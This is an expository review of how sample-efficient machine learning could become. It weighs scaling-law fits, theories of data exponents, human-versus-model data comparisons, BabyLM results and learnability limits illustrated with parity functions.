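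The form of the equation is also in doubt. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) argues that the equation often fits much worse than other methods and has little theoretical support. The equation also treats its penalties as separate, which conflicts with the finding by Xu and colleagues that a shortage of text hurts performance more in large models than in small ones.

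Correcting these faults wouldn't always raise the estimated saving. A huge model trained on little text with an ordinary recipe overfits, so size alone might cut the text needed by less than a factor of seven. But with strong weight decay, the size penalty in experiments by Kim and colleagues shrank with an exponent of 1.02, compared with 0.34 in the Chinchilla formula. The conditions differed, since Kim and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of text, but the exponent for model size evidently depends on the training method as well as on the language.

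The derivation also leaves out every saving that doesn't come from size. Kim and colleagues' baseline had already gained what it could from larger models, using 600 million parameters for 200 million tokens, where the Chinchilla ratio would suggest 10 million parameters. Ensembling gave a further 3.75-fold saving, so the supposed ceiling applies only to enlarging a single model under one recipe.

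### Constants, exponents and floors

Another recipe could have a different curve in three ways, which are easiest to see with loss written as a function of data alone, with model size and other settings at their best for each amount of text:

L(D) = E + A/D^α

In this version, A and α describe data rather than model size. A new method could have a smaller constant A, a larger exponent α or a lower floor E.

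If two recipes share the floor E and the exponent α, the one with the smaller constant A needs less data by the same factor at every scale. This data-efficiency multiplier is (A_old/A_new)^(1/α). Kim and colleagues fitted such a curve to each of their recipes and found exponents between 0.23 and 0.24 and floors between 1.89 and 1.96. At face value, regularisation and ensembling changed little except the constant, so the multiplier of about 5 would persist with any amount of text.

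A better constant may sound like a minor improvement, but a small exponent makes it valuable. With α = 0.24, these reductions in reducible loss (the part above the floor) are worth the following amounts of data:

| Reducible loss divided by | Equivalent to multiplying the data by |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 5.2 | 1,000 |
| 27.5 | 1,000,000 |

With a floor of about 1.9, the drop from 3.75 to 3.17 that Kim and colleagues extrapolate removes roughly a third of the reducible loss. A thousandfold gain in data efficiency would require a loss of about 2.3 on the same 200 million tokens. That is far below 3.17, but the fitted curve does not rule it out, because it does not show how small A could be under another training recipe.

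A steeper exponent saves proportionally more data as the dataset grows. Suppose one recipe has an exponent of 0.24, another has 0.36, and both reach the same loss on 1 billion tokens. If the steeper recipe is trained on 100 billion tokens, the other needs 10 times as much data to match it. At 10 trillion tokens, the other needs 100 times as much. Below 1 billion tokens, the steeper recipe does worse. A method could therefore lose a contest on 100 million tokens even though it would be far better at the scale of commercial models.

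The floor E is also an estimate, of where one recipe's loss curve levels off. That could be above the true irreducible loss if, for instance, the model can't use distant context. Kim and colleagues note that all recipes should level off at the same loss if they would learn the true probabilities given unlimited data and computation. If a new recipe went below an old one's floor, no amount of text would let the old one match it, so the multiplier would be infinite. Current estimates are too rough to rule this out. Refitting the Chinchilla data raised E by 0.12, more than the 0.08 of loss that the corrected fit attributes to Chinchilla's limited data.

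The nearly equal exponents that Kim and colleagues found are weak evidence that every recipe has the same exponent. They fitted each curve, with three adjustable constants, to only four points covering an eightfold range of data, and every point for the best recipe is an extrapolation. They call the analysis preliminary. Their results better support the narrower conclusion that the multiplier did not shrink between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens.

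### Is the exponent a property of the data?

If the structure of language fixed the exponent, better recipes could improve only the constant. One theory, by Sharma and Kaplan, derives the exponent from geometry. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026) explains the derivation. Suppose d independent coordinates describe each piece of data, and the model has to learn a smooth function of them. If we divide the space into N small cubes of side s, then N = s^(−d), so halving the sides takes 2^d times as many cubes. If the model fits a straight-line approximation inside each cube, its error is proportional to s² and its squared error to s⁴. The loss therefore falls as N^(−4/d). With 40 coordinates the exponent is 0.1, and with 100 it is 0.04.

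Succi and colleagues conclude that any dataset with d above 40 must have an exponent below 0.1. But they introduce 4/d as a lower bound on the exponent, so the exponent could be larger. The derivation also depends on the learner. A model that stores one value per cube gets 2/d, one that fits straight lines gets 4/d, and one that fits quadratic curves would get 6/d if the function were smooth enough. The number of dimensions, d, also depends partly on the learner, because a model that discovers which features matter has fewer dimensions to cover. Succi and colleagues say language models reduce several thousand dimensions to about 100.

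Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, base their prediction on the text itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−c). A model can learn the link only if it stands out from coincidence. In a text of P tokens, coincidences have a strength of about 1/√P, so the longest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2c)).
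2. More context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that further context could still remove falls as n^(−g).
3. Together, these imply that the reducible loss falls as P^(−g/(2c)).

The team measured c and g on two datasets and compared the predicted exponents with real training runs. For TinyStories, a set of simple machine-written stories, c was 0.88 and g was 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141 ± 0.025. The training curves matched both predictions over most of the range tested, without any constants adjusted to fit. This is the best evidence so far that the data exponent of ordinary language models comes from language.

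It is not yet evidence of a limit on all learners. The second step assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever context is within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks to fail at this and do worse, but other learners might do better. In artificial languages built from nested rules, transformers behaved as the theory predicts, while convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detector at every position, learned from less data. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility of an undiscovered class of methods with steeper exponents. They also expect that constants could differ substantially within the known class. Their tests covered links across a few tens of tokens, while current systems can read more than 100,000 at once.

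Barkeshli and colleagues give a simple case in which a transformer's scaling exponent was clearly not the best possible. They trained a small transformer on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points, where the next point depends only on the current one. The loss followed a power law even though the data contained none, so a power law in training need not come from one in the data. As the amount of data grew, the loss fell with an average exponent of 0.75. A short calculation proves that a program that only counted how often each point followed another would have an exponent of 1. Counting works better because it is based from the start on the assumption that only the current point matters. Nobody knows an equally good assumption for English, but the example shows that a limit on learning can't be inferred directly from a transformer's scaling curve.

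The measured exponents for real text also vary a great deal:

| Estimate | Data exponent | Times as much text to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, assuming a floor of zero | 0.095 | 1,500 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, Wikipedia | 0.14 | 140 |
| Cagnetta and colleagues, TinyStories | 0.19 | 42 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.23–0.24 | 18–20 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | 12 |
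| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.37 | 6.7 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | about 0.5 | 4 |

This variation comes partly from differences in the text, the models and the amount of training, and partly from the fitting. Leaving out the irreducible loss can make an exponent look less than half its real size, according to Barkeshli and colleagues. Hoffmann's and Besiroglu's estimates differ even though they describe the same training runs. An extrapolation across many orders of magnitude depends heavily on which row's estimates it uses.

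### Choosing the examples

Scaling laws normally describe learning from randomly chosen data. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the examples are chosen deliberately. Random data become repetitive, so a learner usually learns less from each new example than from the one before. If it could train only on examples that still added information, its error might fall much faster.

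The team first worked this out for a perceptron, a very simple classifier that draws one boundary between two classes. With random examples its error falls in proportion to 1/P, where P is the number of examples. Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary, helps at first, but the error then returns to the same 1/P decline with no lasting advantage in the exponent. To do better, the selection has to become stricter as the pool grows. With a perfect ranking of difficulty, the error then falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. (When the pool is small, keeping the easiest examples works better, because the learner has not yet mastered the basics.)

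Experiments with image classifiers also showed errors falling faster than a power law. But most of the ten rankings the team tested did poorly on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and the best required a lot of computation and a label for every image. The team then devised a ranking that needed less computation and no labels, and performed about as well. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023), however, found that selecting by score generally fails when a developer keeps 30 per cent of the data or less, the range where the exponential gains should appear.

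Sorscher and colleagues showed that a power law need not hold when someone chooses the data. The result is less relevant to sample efficiency because P counts only the examples kept. Someone still has to collect the larger pool and run a program over all of it to rank the examples. The method could help a developer with a trillion mediocre tokens, but it offers much less to one with only 100 million.

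### Small exponents as a wall

Other researchers see the slow improvement of neural networks as a sign that progress will soon become unaffordable. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) combines a theoretical argument with results from 1,058 papers. The theory starts from the statistical rule that typical error falls no faster than 1/√n with n examples, so halving the error takes at least four times the data. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, computation grows as n², and halving the error takes at least 16 times the computation. In general, the computation required grows with at least the fourth power of the improvement.

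Published results looked much worse. On ImageNet, computation had grown as roughly the ninth power of the improvement, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. The more optimistic of two projections was that cutting the error rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent would take 100,000 times as much computation and cost about $100 billion.

Only a small part of this is proved, and Thompson and colleagues call even the fourth-power rule a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It doesn't hold for every task, since the perceptron's error falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n. The ninth power is a trend across papers that differed in many ways besides computation, and computation explained 43 per cent of the variation in performance. The projections are even less certain, because another curve fitted the past results about equally well but implied 100 million times more computation for the same 5 per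 cent target.

Thompson and colleagues took the gap between the fourth and ninth powers as a sign that methods could improve, and estimated that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, algorithms alone would supply the missing factor of 100,000 in 15 years. At the later estimate of about threefold a year for language models, they would take between 10 and 11 years. Magic's reported 48-fold saving on private code is another example of changing the method instead of scaling up the old one. None of this contradicts the original projection of what would have happened without new methods.

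One of Thompson and colleagues' simulations is more informative about sample efficiency than their projections. In it, 10 out of 1,000 possible factors determined the outcome. A model restricted to those 10 needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while a model that included all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation that favoured explanations with few factors reduced the 1,500 to 175. The task was the same each time, so the hundredfold range came entirely from the assumptions built into the model.

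Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, make a stronger claim, that scaling can't make language models reliable enough for science. They start from the exponents that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020: 0.095 for data, 0.075 for model size and 0.05 for computation. Even with a generous exponent of 0.1, reducing the error tenfold would take 10^10 times the resources. With the exponent for computation, it would take 10^20 times as much. The Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling and is known to be slow, needs only 100 times the samples for the same reduction.

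The arithmetic is right, but it treats the loss as an error that could fall to zero. The corrected Chinchilla formula puts Chinchilla's loss at 1.97, of which 1.82 is irreducible. No learner, however efficient, could therefore reach the loss of 0.197 that the 10^20 figure assumes. Reducing only the part above the floor by a factor of ten would take about 540 times the data and 750 times the parameters, or some 400,000 times the computation. That is still a formidable increase, but it is more than 14 orders of magnitude smaller than 10^20.

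Coveney and Succi offer two explanations for the small exponents. One is that networks turn well-behaved inputs into outputs with frequent extreme values, which take more data to estimate. The other draws on Calude and Longo's result that large datasets contain many accidental correlations because of their size. That result doesn't establish how fast a particular learner improves, and the link from either explanation to an exponent of 0.1 is conjecture.

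In their 2026 reply to the objection about irreducible loss, Succi and colleagues accept that the floor may exist but argue that it changes little in practice. Once the floor makes up most of the loss, extra resources reduce the total by only a tiny percentage. This is true, and it supports their economic point that scale alone is an expensive way to improve. But that percentage is a misleading measure of learning ability, because it shrinks as a learner gets closer to the floor and so ranks better learners lower. By the corrected formula, 1 per cent more data would lower Chinchilla's total loss by about 0.014 per cent, but a better learner with a tenth of Chinchilla's data penalty would improve by only 0.0014 per cent.

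Coveney and Succi's concern has more force for questions that have one right answer, where the irreducible error is zero. But the exponents come from predicting ordinary text, and accuracy on such questions can improve without the loss on that text falling. For example, Magic's model and DeepSeek V4 Pro had similar pretraining losses but scored very differently on competition problems after further training. Coveney and Succi concede that loss is an even poorer measure for models trained to reason. They also describe their exponents as "wall-free, for now", because more resources still help. They recommend methods built on a better understanding of each problem, which makes sense only if a different learner could do better than the scaling curve predicts.

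## What the comparison with human learning shows

People are the main reason to think that far more efficient learning is possible. The argument has four steps:

1. People reach general competence from little data.
2. The brain is a physical system, so what it does breaks no law of physics or mathematics.
3. Learning that efficiently is therefore possible.
4. Machines use far more data, so they have room to improve.

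Few people dispute the second step. The argument requires only that the brain is physical, which people can accept even if they deny that it works like a computer. People disagree about whether humans really learn from little data, and whether a brain's abilities are evidence about machines that work differently.

### How much language people take in

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years. According to Kili Technology's *Data Story* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 150,000 for every word the person took in. Patel puts the ratio close to a million because he assumes the largest models train on up to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

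The amount of language people hear also varies widely. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a lower bound of 100,000 words a month, for homes with little speech, and an upper bound of a million, for homes with a lot.

| Person | Words taken in | DeepSeek V4 Pro's tokens per word |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5, little speech | 6 million | 5.5 million |
| Age 5, a lot of speech | 60 million | 550,000 |
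| Age 20, little speech and no reading | 30 million | 1.1 million |
| Age 18, Patel's assumption | 210 million | 157,000 |
| Age 20, a lot of speech and two or three books a week | 400 million | 83,000 |

Tokens are usually shorter than words, so counting both sides in words would lower these ratios by about a quarter.

None of these ratios is a data-efficiency multiplier, because a multiplier compares two learners at the same level of performance. DeepSeek V4 Pro has learned more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any person could, and part of its 33 trillion tokens went toward that breadth. People are also worse at predicting the next word than even the language models of 2022, so they would never match the models if performance were measured by loss. Frank adds that researchers often test models on complex reasoning but give children simple tasks with plenty of help.

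A young child is a better example, because breadth is not a factor. Frank points out that even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. In 2023, language models trained on similar amounts of text produced incoherent continuations and could not learn from examples in a prompt.

### Evolution as pretraining

A common reply is that people do not start from scratch. Evolution shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years, so a newborn may be more like a pretrained model than a randomly initialized one.

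The size of the genome limits how far this can be true. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits. That makes 750 megabytes. (Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each pair.) DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to DeepSeek, and would fill 800 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so the genome has about one bit for every 25,000 synapses. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science site, adds that genes do not vary with the language a child grows up speaking, so whatever they store must suit every language.

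The genome cannot hold a trained network, but it could hold instructions for building and training one. Patel thinks evolution probably found the brain's loss functions and training settings, while the learning happens within a lifetime. Evolution may also have supplied reward functions, such as hunger, pain, curiosity and the desire for company, which direct a child's attention to useful experience.

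A small amount of information of this kind can greatly reduce the data needed for learning. In the simulation by Thompson and colleagues, knowing which 10 of 1,000 factors mattered cut the data needed by a factor of 100, and listing those 10 takes only about 78 bits. Evolution could therefore have contributed a lot to human learning even though the genome is small. The genome's size shows that this contribution was a compact inductive bias, since it leaves little room for stored knowledge.

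If that is right, machines could become much more sample-efficient by acquiring a similar bias, but someone would have to find it. The LessWrong post that discusses EfficientZero V2's Atari scores treats each animal's life as one trial in evolution's search. It suggests that curiosity may be easy to rediscover, while drives more finely adapted to human life may take a lot of computation to reproduce.

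### A game without familiar cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. Then they changed its appearance in several ways but kept the layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

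| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As above for empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
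| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues about objects removed | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the objects were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With all the visual cues gone, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

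The most general expectations mattered most. Players did worse without the idea that a distinct object is worth investigating than without the knowledge that keys open doors. Infants also seem to acquire these expectations in roughly that order, from general to specific, beginning with a basic notion of objects by about two months. The experiment cannot separate what the players inherited through evolution from what they learned as children, but they had all of it before the game began.

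The team compared people with machines on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for the learning agents of the time. People finished the small game with about 3,000 key presses, or 6,500 after the team disguised its appearance. An agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million for either version. Removing the cues therefore reduced the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, which leaves a large advantage unexplained. People could still use some of what they knew in the disguised game, because gravity and the arrow keys worked as usual. When the team also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys in the full game, team members struggled to finish it, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

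In further tests on the small game, the agent needed more steps only when things that worked alike no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, which has a built-in assumption that similar patterns mean similar things. So the agent had one useful prior and, like people, did worse without it.

A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a more direct test, in which researchers hand-coded human-like assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a learning program. The program then learned Atari-style games nearly as fast as people. Byrnes objects that it did not use deep learning, so it is not evidence about the networks in dispute. The result still suggests that the right built-in assumptions can produce much of the speed of human learning without an unusual learning method, at least in simple games.

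Priors can also mislead. In another of Dubey's games, a princess was visible and rewards were hidden elsewhere. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, so a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Sight, touch and conversation

Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. Counting words alone might therefore miss most of their data.

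The LessWrong post estimates how much information reaches a child through the eyes. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The two eyes see nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20 per cent. That gives 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the roughly 200 million seconds a child is awake before the age of 12. At 4 bits per token, the 40 trillion tokens used to train the largest open models hold about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so by this count the child has received about 15 times as much information.

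Patel puts all of a person's sensory experience up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At 4 bits per token, the estimate for sight alone comes to 600 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the top of Patel's range. Much of the difference probably depends on how repetition is counted. A child who looks at the same room for an hour receives an enormous number of bits through the optic nerve but learns very little.

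People who lack a sense provide better evidence than either estimate. Byrnes estimates that sight provides more than 99 per cent of sensory data, yet people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel makes the same point about deaf people, and argues that those who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Neither cites a study, and both mean general intelligence, not skills that depend on the missing sense.

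If they are right, the volume of sensory data cannot explain human efficiency. But a blind child still handles objects, moves about and talks with people who respond. The child could learn far more from a small amount of that experience than its size in bits suggests, because the child chooses what to try next and finds out what happens, while a model trained on text written by strangers has no such choice.

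Attempts to give models these advantages have not helped so far. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on amounts of text that a child might hear, had separate categories for models that learn from pictures and for models that learn by interacting with a teacher. The organisers dropped both in 2026, partly because of low participation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry using pictures beat the organisers' baselines and that no interactive entry beat those trained on text alone. But the picture category drew only one entry in 2025, and the processed image data that the organisers supplied may have held models back, so these failures are weak evidence about what pictures or conversation could contribute.

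### The size of the brain

Larger models need less text to reach a given loss, and the brain may be larger than any current model. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 to 20 times as large as outsiders guess the largest commercial models to be, and over 90 times as large as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The LessWrong post argues that a lifetime limits how much an animal can experience, so evolution could improve learning more by adding synapses than by increasing experience.

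Patel replies that, under the Chinchilla formula, size alone can yield at most tenfold savings. The formula can also be applied to a learner like the brain, with 150 trillion parameters and 200 million training tokens. With the corrected constants, it gives a loss of about 3.74, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla. The brain-sized model would typically give the correct token a probability of about 1 in 42, while Chinchilla would give it 1 in 7. By this formula, a learner of the brain's size would still be a poor language model after 18 years.

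No one has tested the formula anywhere near 750,000 parameters per token, and improved training recipes already do much better than it predicts when data is scarce. The calculation is therefore evidence only against the idea that a standard recipe plus a brain-sized network would explain human learning. A larger network could still help a great deal when combined with other changes.

It is also uncertain how synapses compare with parameters. In one study, it took an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate the electrical behaviour of a single nerve cell, which might mean that the brain is equivalent to a much larger network than its synapse count suggests. Byrnes doubts this, because much of a cell's complicated behaviour may do nothing useful. He also rejects the idea that the brain is an enormous language model, because brains keep learning throughout life and plan with a model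 of the world, and the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

### New skills after pretraining

The replies about evolution and childhood are weaker once a model has finished pretraining, because it then has a rich background too. Patel argues that it still learns new skills slowly. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for each skill they want a model to have, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might try it once or twice.

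Much of this evidence is indirect. Job advertisements and the revenue of data suppliers show what developers buy, but not how little data a model could learn from. A developer that will sell a skill in millions of conversations can afford to buy many examples even if they make the skill only slightly more reliable. Repeated attempts at one problem mostly use computation, since the only data from outside are the problem and a way to check the answer.

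A pretrained model can also learn some things almost at once. The LessWrong post points out that leading models often pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example or use new software correctly after reading its documentation. This works best when the new material combines ideas the model already has. But the model has to read the documentation again in the next conversation.

Driving is the hardest example to explain away. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, after perhaps 93,000 waking hours of other experience. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is over 300 million hours, or about 3,500 times the teenager's waking life. Tesla has probably trained on only a fraction of those miles, though.

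The LessWrong post attributes much of this difference to the computer in the car. Its 16 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 32 billion parameters, thousands of times fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. Byrnes answers that no known general algorithm could learn to drive from 18 years of varied experience and 30 hours of lessons, even on a larger computer. He argues that if one existed, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did. The post's author accepts that some ideas are missing but estimates a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 would learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving. Nobody has run that experiment, which would be a fairer test than any comparison of total miles.

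### Models trained on a child's share of words

BabyLM avoids many of these problems by limiting how much language a model can train on. Since 2023, entrants have trained models from scratch on at most 100 million words in the main category and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers chose the 100-million-word limit to reflect how much language a 13-year-old has heard. They calculate that Chinchilla saw over 10,000 words for every word a child of that age has heard.

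The standard collection has about 28 million words from conversations with children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from Simple English Wikipedia. Most of the rest is adult conversation. Entrants may substitute other text. Since 2025, they may train a model on at most ten times the word limit, counting repeats, which usually means ten passes through the text. The organisers added this rule because more computation had been producing better scores, which favoured wealthier teams, and because children do not hear the same sentence hundreds of times.

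The most successful methods changed the training objective or the architecture. GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In 2025 the prizes for language tasks went to a diffusion model and to a method that hides the words that are hardest for the model to predict. Many teams instead tried to imitate childhood by presenting simple sentences first. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that changes to the objective or architecture again worked better. The 2025 winner in the main category scored 58.4 on language tasks, below the 63.0 scored by the best GPT-BERT baseline.

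Language models have nearly closed the gap with people on ordinary grammar. The usual test, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "the keys are" and "the keys is", and measures how often a model assigns the correct one a higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives GPT-BERT's accuracy as 81 per cent when trained on 10 million words and 86 per cent on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and a group's combined judgement reaches 96 per cent. However, a third of GPT-BERT's training text came from Cosmopedia, which a larger language model wrote, so GPT-BERT indirectly relied on more data than those word counts include.

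Language models trained on about as many words as a young child hears still do poorly on harder grammar. Bazin and colleagues describe a test of constructions that children rarely hear but still master. A model trained on 10 million words got 65 per cent right, where guessing would give 50. Models did hardly better than chance at turning statements into questions, even when trained on 50 million words. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process syntax much as adults do.

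Other abilities are further behind. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) compares four models trained on 100 million words under the 2026 rules:

| What the test requires | Random guessing | Best of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 50 | 78.2 |
| Applying a known property to a new kind of thing | 50 | 57.8 |
| Using context to judge what is plausible | 50 | 55.4 |
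| Judging everyday physical actions | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| Keeping track of what is in each box as things move | 20 | 22.3 |

The leaders in the 10-million-word category look similar. On 8 September 2026 the top model had an overall score of 42.25, and the best model from another team had 41.80. The score averages nine measures with different scales, so it is not a percentage of correct answers. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Qiushi Engine, an AI system that runs its own research, developed the model that led the public leaderboard that day. The leading entries scored between 36.1 and 40.7 on everyday physical judgement, around the level of guessing.

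Models of this size also don't reliably learn from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the mechanism needed for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 12 times the language a person takes in by age 18.

Transcripts of conversations with children do not seem to be better training material for language models than other text. Bazin and colleagues report that models trained on 4.3 million words of these conversations scored the same on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, as models trained on Wikipedia. They conclude that either children have a very different inductive bias or they use something that transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking.

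BabyLM shows what small models can learn in about ten epochs, which may be far less than a model could learn from 100 million words. Entrants in the Slowrun contest used a similar amount of text but trained ensembles of much larger models for far longer. The two contests use different tests, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap the extra computation would close. According to Wilcox (2025), the first BabyLM contest proved that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles how a child learns.

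### What people conclude from the gap

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve, and that enlarging current models will not close the gap. He thinks the models can still be important, and profitable despite learning inefficiently, because a company can spread the high cost of training one over billions of conversations. He expects models to have more trouble in jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, and leaves open whether AI systems doing research could discover how to learn as efficiently as people without already having that ability.

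According to the LessWrong post, fair comparisons remove most of the gap. Closing the rest would require better world models, replay of past experience, synthetic data and a way to keep learning after training, all of which exist in some form. Most of these methods save data by using more computation. The post therefore finds no sign of a barrier, but also no sign of an undiscovered algorithm that is radically better and needs little computation.

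Byrnes does expect such an algorithm. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He bases this mainly on his view of how much computation the brain performs and only in small part on sample efficiency, so evidence that the gap is smaller than it looks would change his estimate little.

Yarrow Bouchard, who is sceptical that human-level AI is near, agrees that something fundamental is missing but draws the opposite conclusion about timing. One of Bouchard's examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play, before it began practising against itself. Bouchard lists data efficiency among six unsolved research problems, along with others such as reliability and learning from video, and thinks it very unlikely that researchers will solve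 them all within five to ten years. Bouchard also thinks nobody can predict a scientific discovery, so nobody can say how long it will take after that. But if discoveries can't be predicted, it is also hard to be confident that this one won't come soon.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, thinks focusing on this weakness is a mistake. He accepts that the brain is an existence proof but doubts that copying its strengths will produce the most interesting AI, and suggests that doing so might take $100 trillion of research. He argues that existing methods will transform the world anyway, so laboratories should build on them. Patel answered that studying the differences shows what remains to be solved, and that if models are this useful without human-like learning, models that had it would be far more powerful. Lambert's argument is about where to spend money and is compatible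 with any view of how efficient machines could become.

### What an existence proof rules out

A lower bound on the data that every physical learner needs can't be higher than what people need. An ordinary 18-year-old can hold a conversation and learn a trade after about 200 million words, so any proof that every learner needs at least a trillion words to do this must contain a mistake. The true bound could be much lower than the human figure, because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which don't require the most efficient learner possible.

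However, the 18-year-old also had a body, perhaps 150 trillion synapses, and an inherited inductive bias, or set of useful assumptions. Human learning therefore doesn't rule out a proof that learners need vast amounts of data if they lack such assumptions, if they receive only text, or if they are networks that learn by backpropagation, the standard way of working out corrections to the parameters. The brain almost certainly doesn't use backpropagation. Today's methods could therefore face a real barrier even though machines in general do not.

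The human example also doesn't help much in judging how hard it would be to find a better method. The genome's instructions for building a human learner take up at most 750 megabytes, and the part that concerns learning is probably much smaller, but even short instructions can take a very long time to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years. Engineers can search deliberately and study the brain as they go, which should be faster, but nobody knows by how much. Byrnes and Bouchard can therefore accept the same existence proof and still disagree by decades about when anyone will build such a machine.

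## Which limits on learning can be proved

Humans show that some learner can succeed with little data, but a lower bound has to cover every learner in a class. Learning theory has proofs of three kinds of limit. An information limit applies when the examples do not determine the answer, so any learner has to guess. A computational limit applies when the examples determine the answer but no fast program can compute it. A method limit applies only to learners that use their data in one specific way.

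The same puzzle can illustrate all three. Each input is a row of 100 bits (zeros and ones), and somebody has secretly chosen a subset of the positions. The label is 1 if the row has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call this rule a parity function. The learner sees random rows with their labels and must predict the labels of new rows. There are 2^100 possible subsets, or about 10^30.

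### Solving the puzzle with 110 examples

Every labelled row is an equation. Let s₁ be 1 if position 1 belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not, and likewise for the other positions. Only odd and even matter, so 1 + 1 counts as 0. With three positions, the examples might be:

1. Row 110 has label 1, so s₁ + s₂ = 1.
2. Row 011 has label 1, so s₂ + s₃ = 1.
3. Row 111 has label 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

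Adding equation 1 to equation 3 leaves s₃ = 1. Equation 2 then gives s₂ = 0, and equation 1 gives s₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is positions 1 and 3.

This procedure, Gaussian elimination, works just as well with 100 positions. Each label gives at most one bit of information, so fewer than 100 examples cannot reliably identify one subset among 2^100. With 110 random examples, the chance that more than one subset fits is below 1 in 1,000. The time needed to solve m equations in d unknowns grows as md², according to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026). For 110 equations in 100 unknowns, that is about a million steps, which a computer finishes almost instantly.

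### How many examples any learner needs

The field's standard definition of learning, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, comes from a 1984 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The learner receives random inputs labelled by an unknown function from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new inputs from the same source (Servedio, 2025, *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*).

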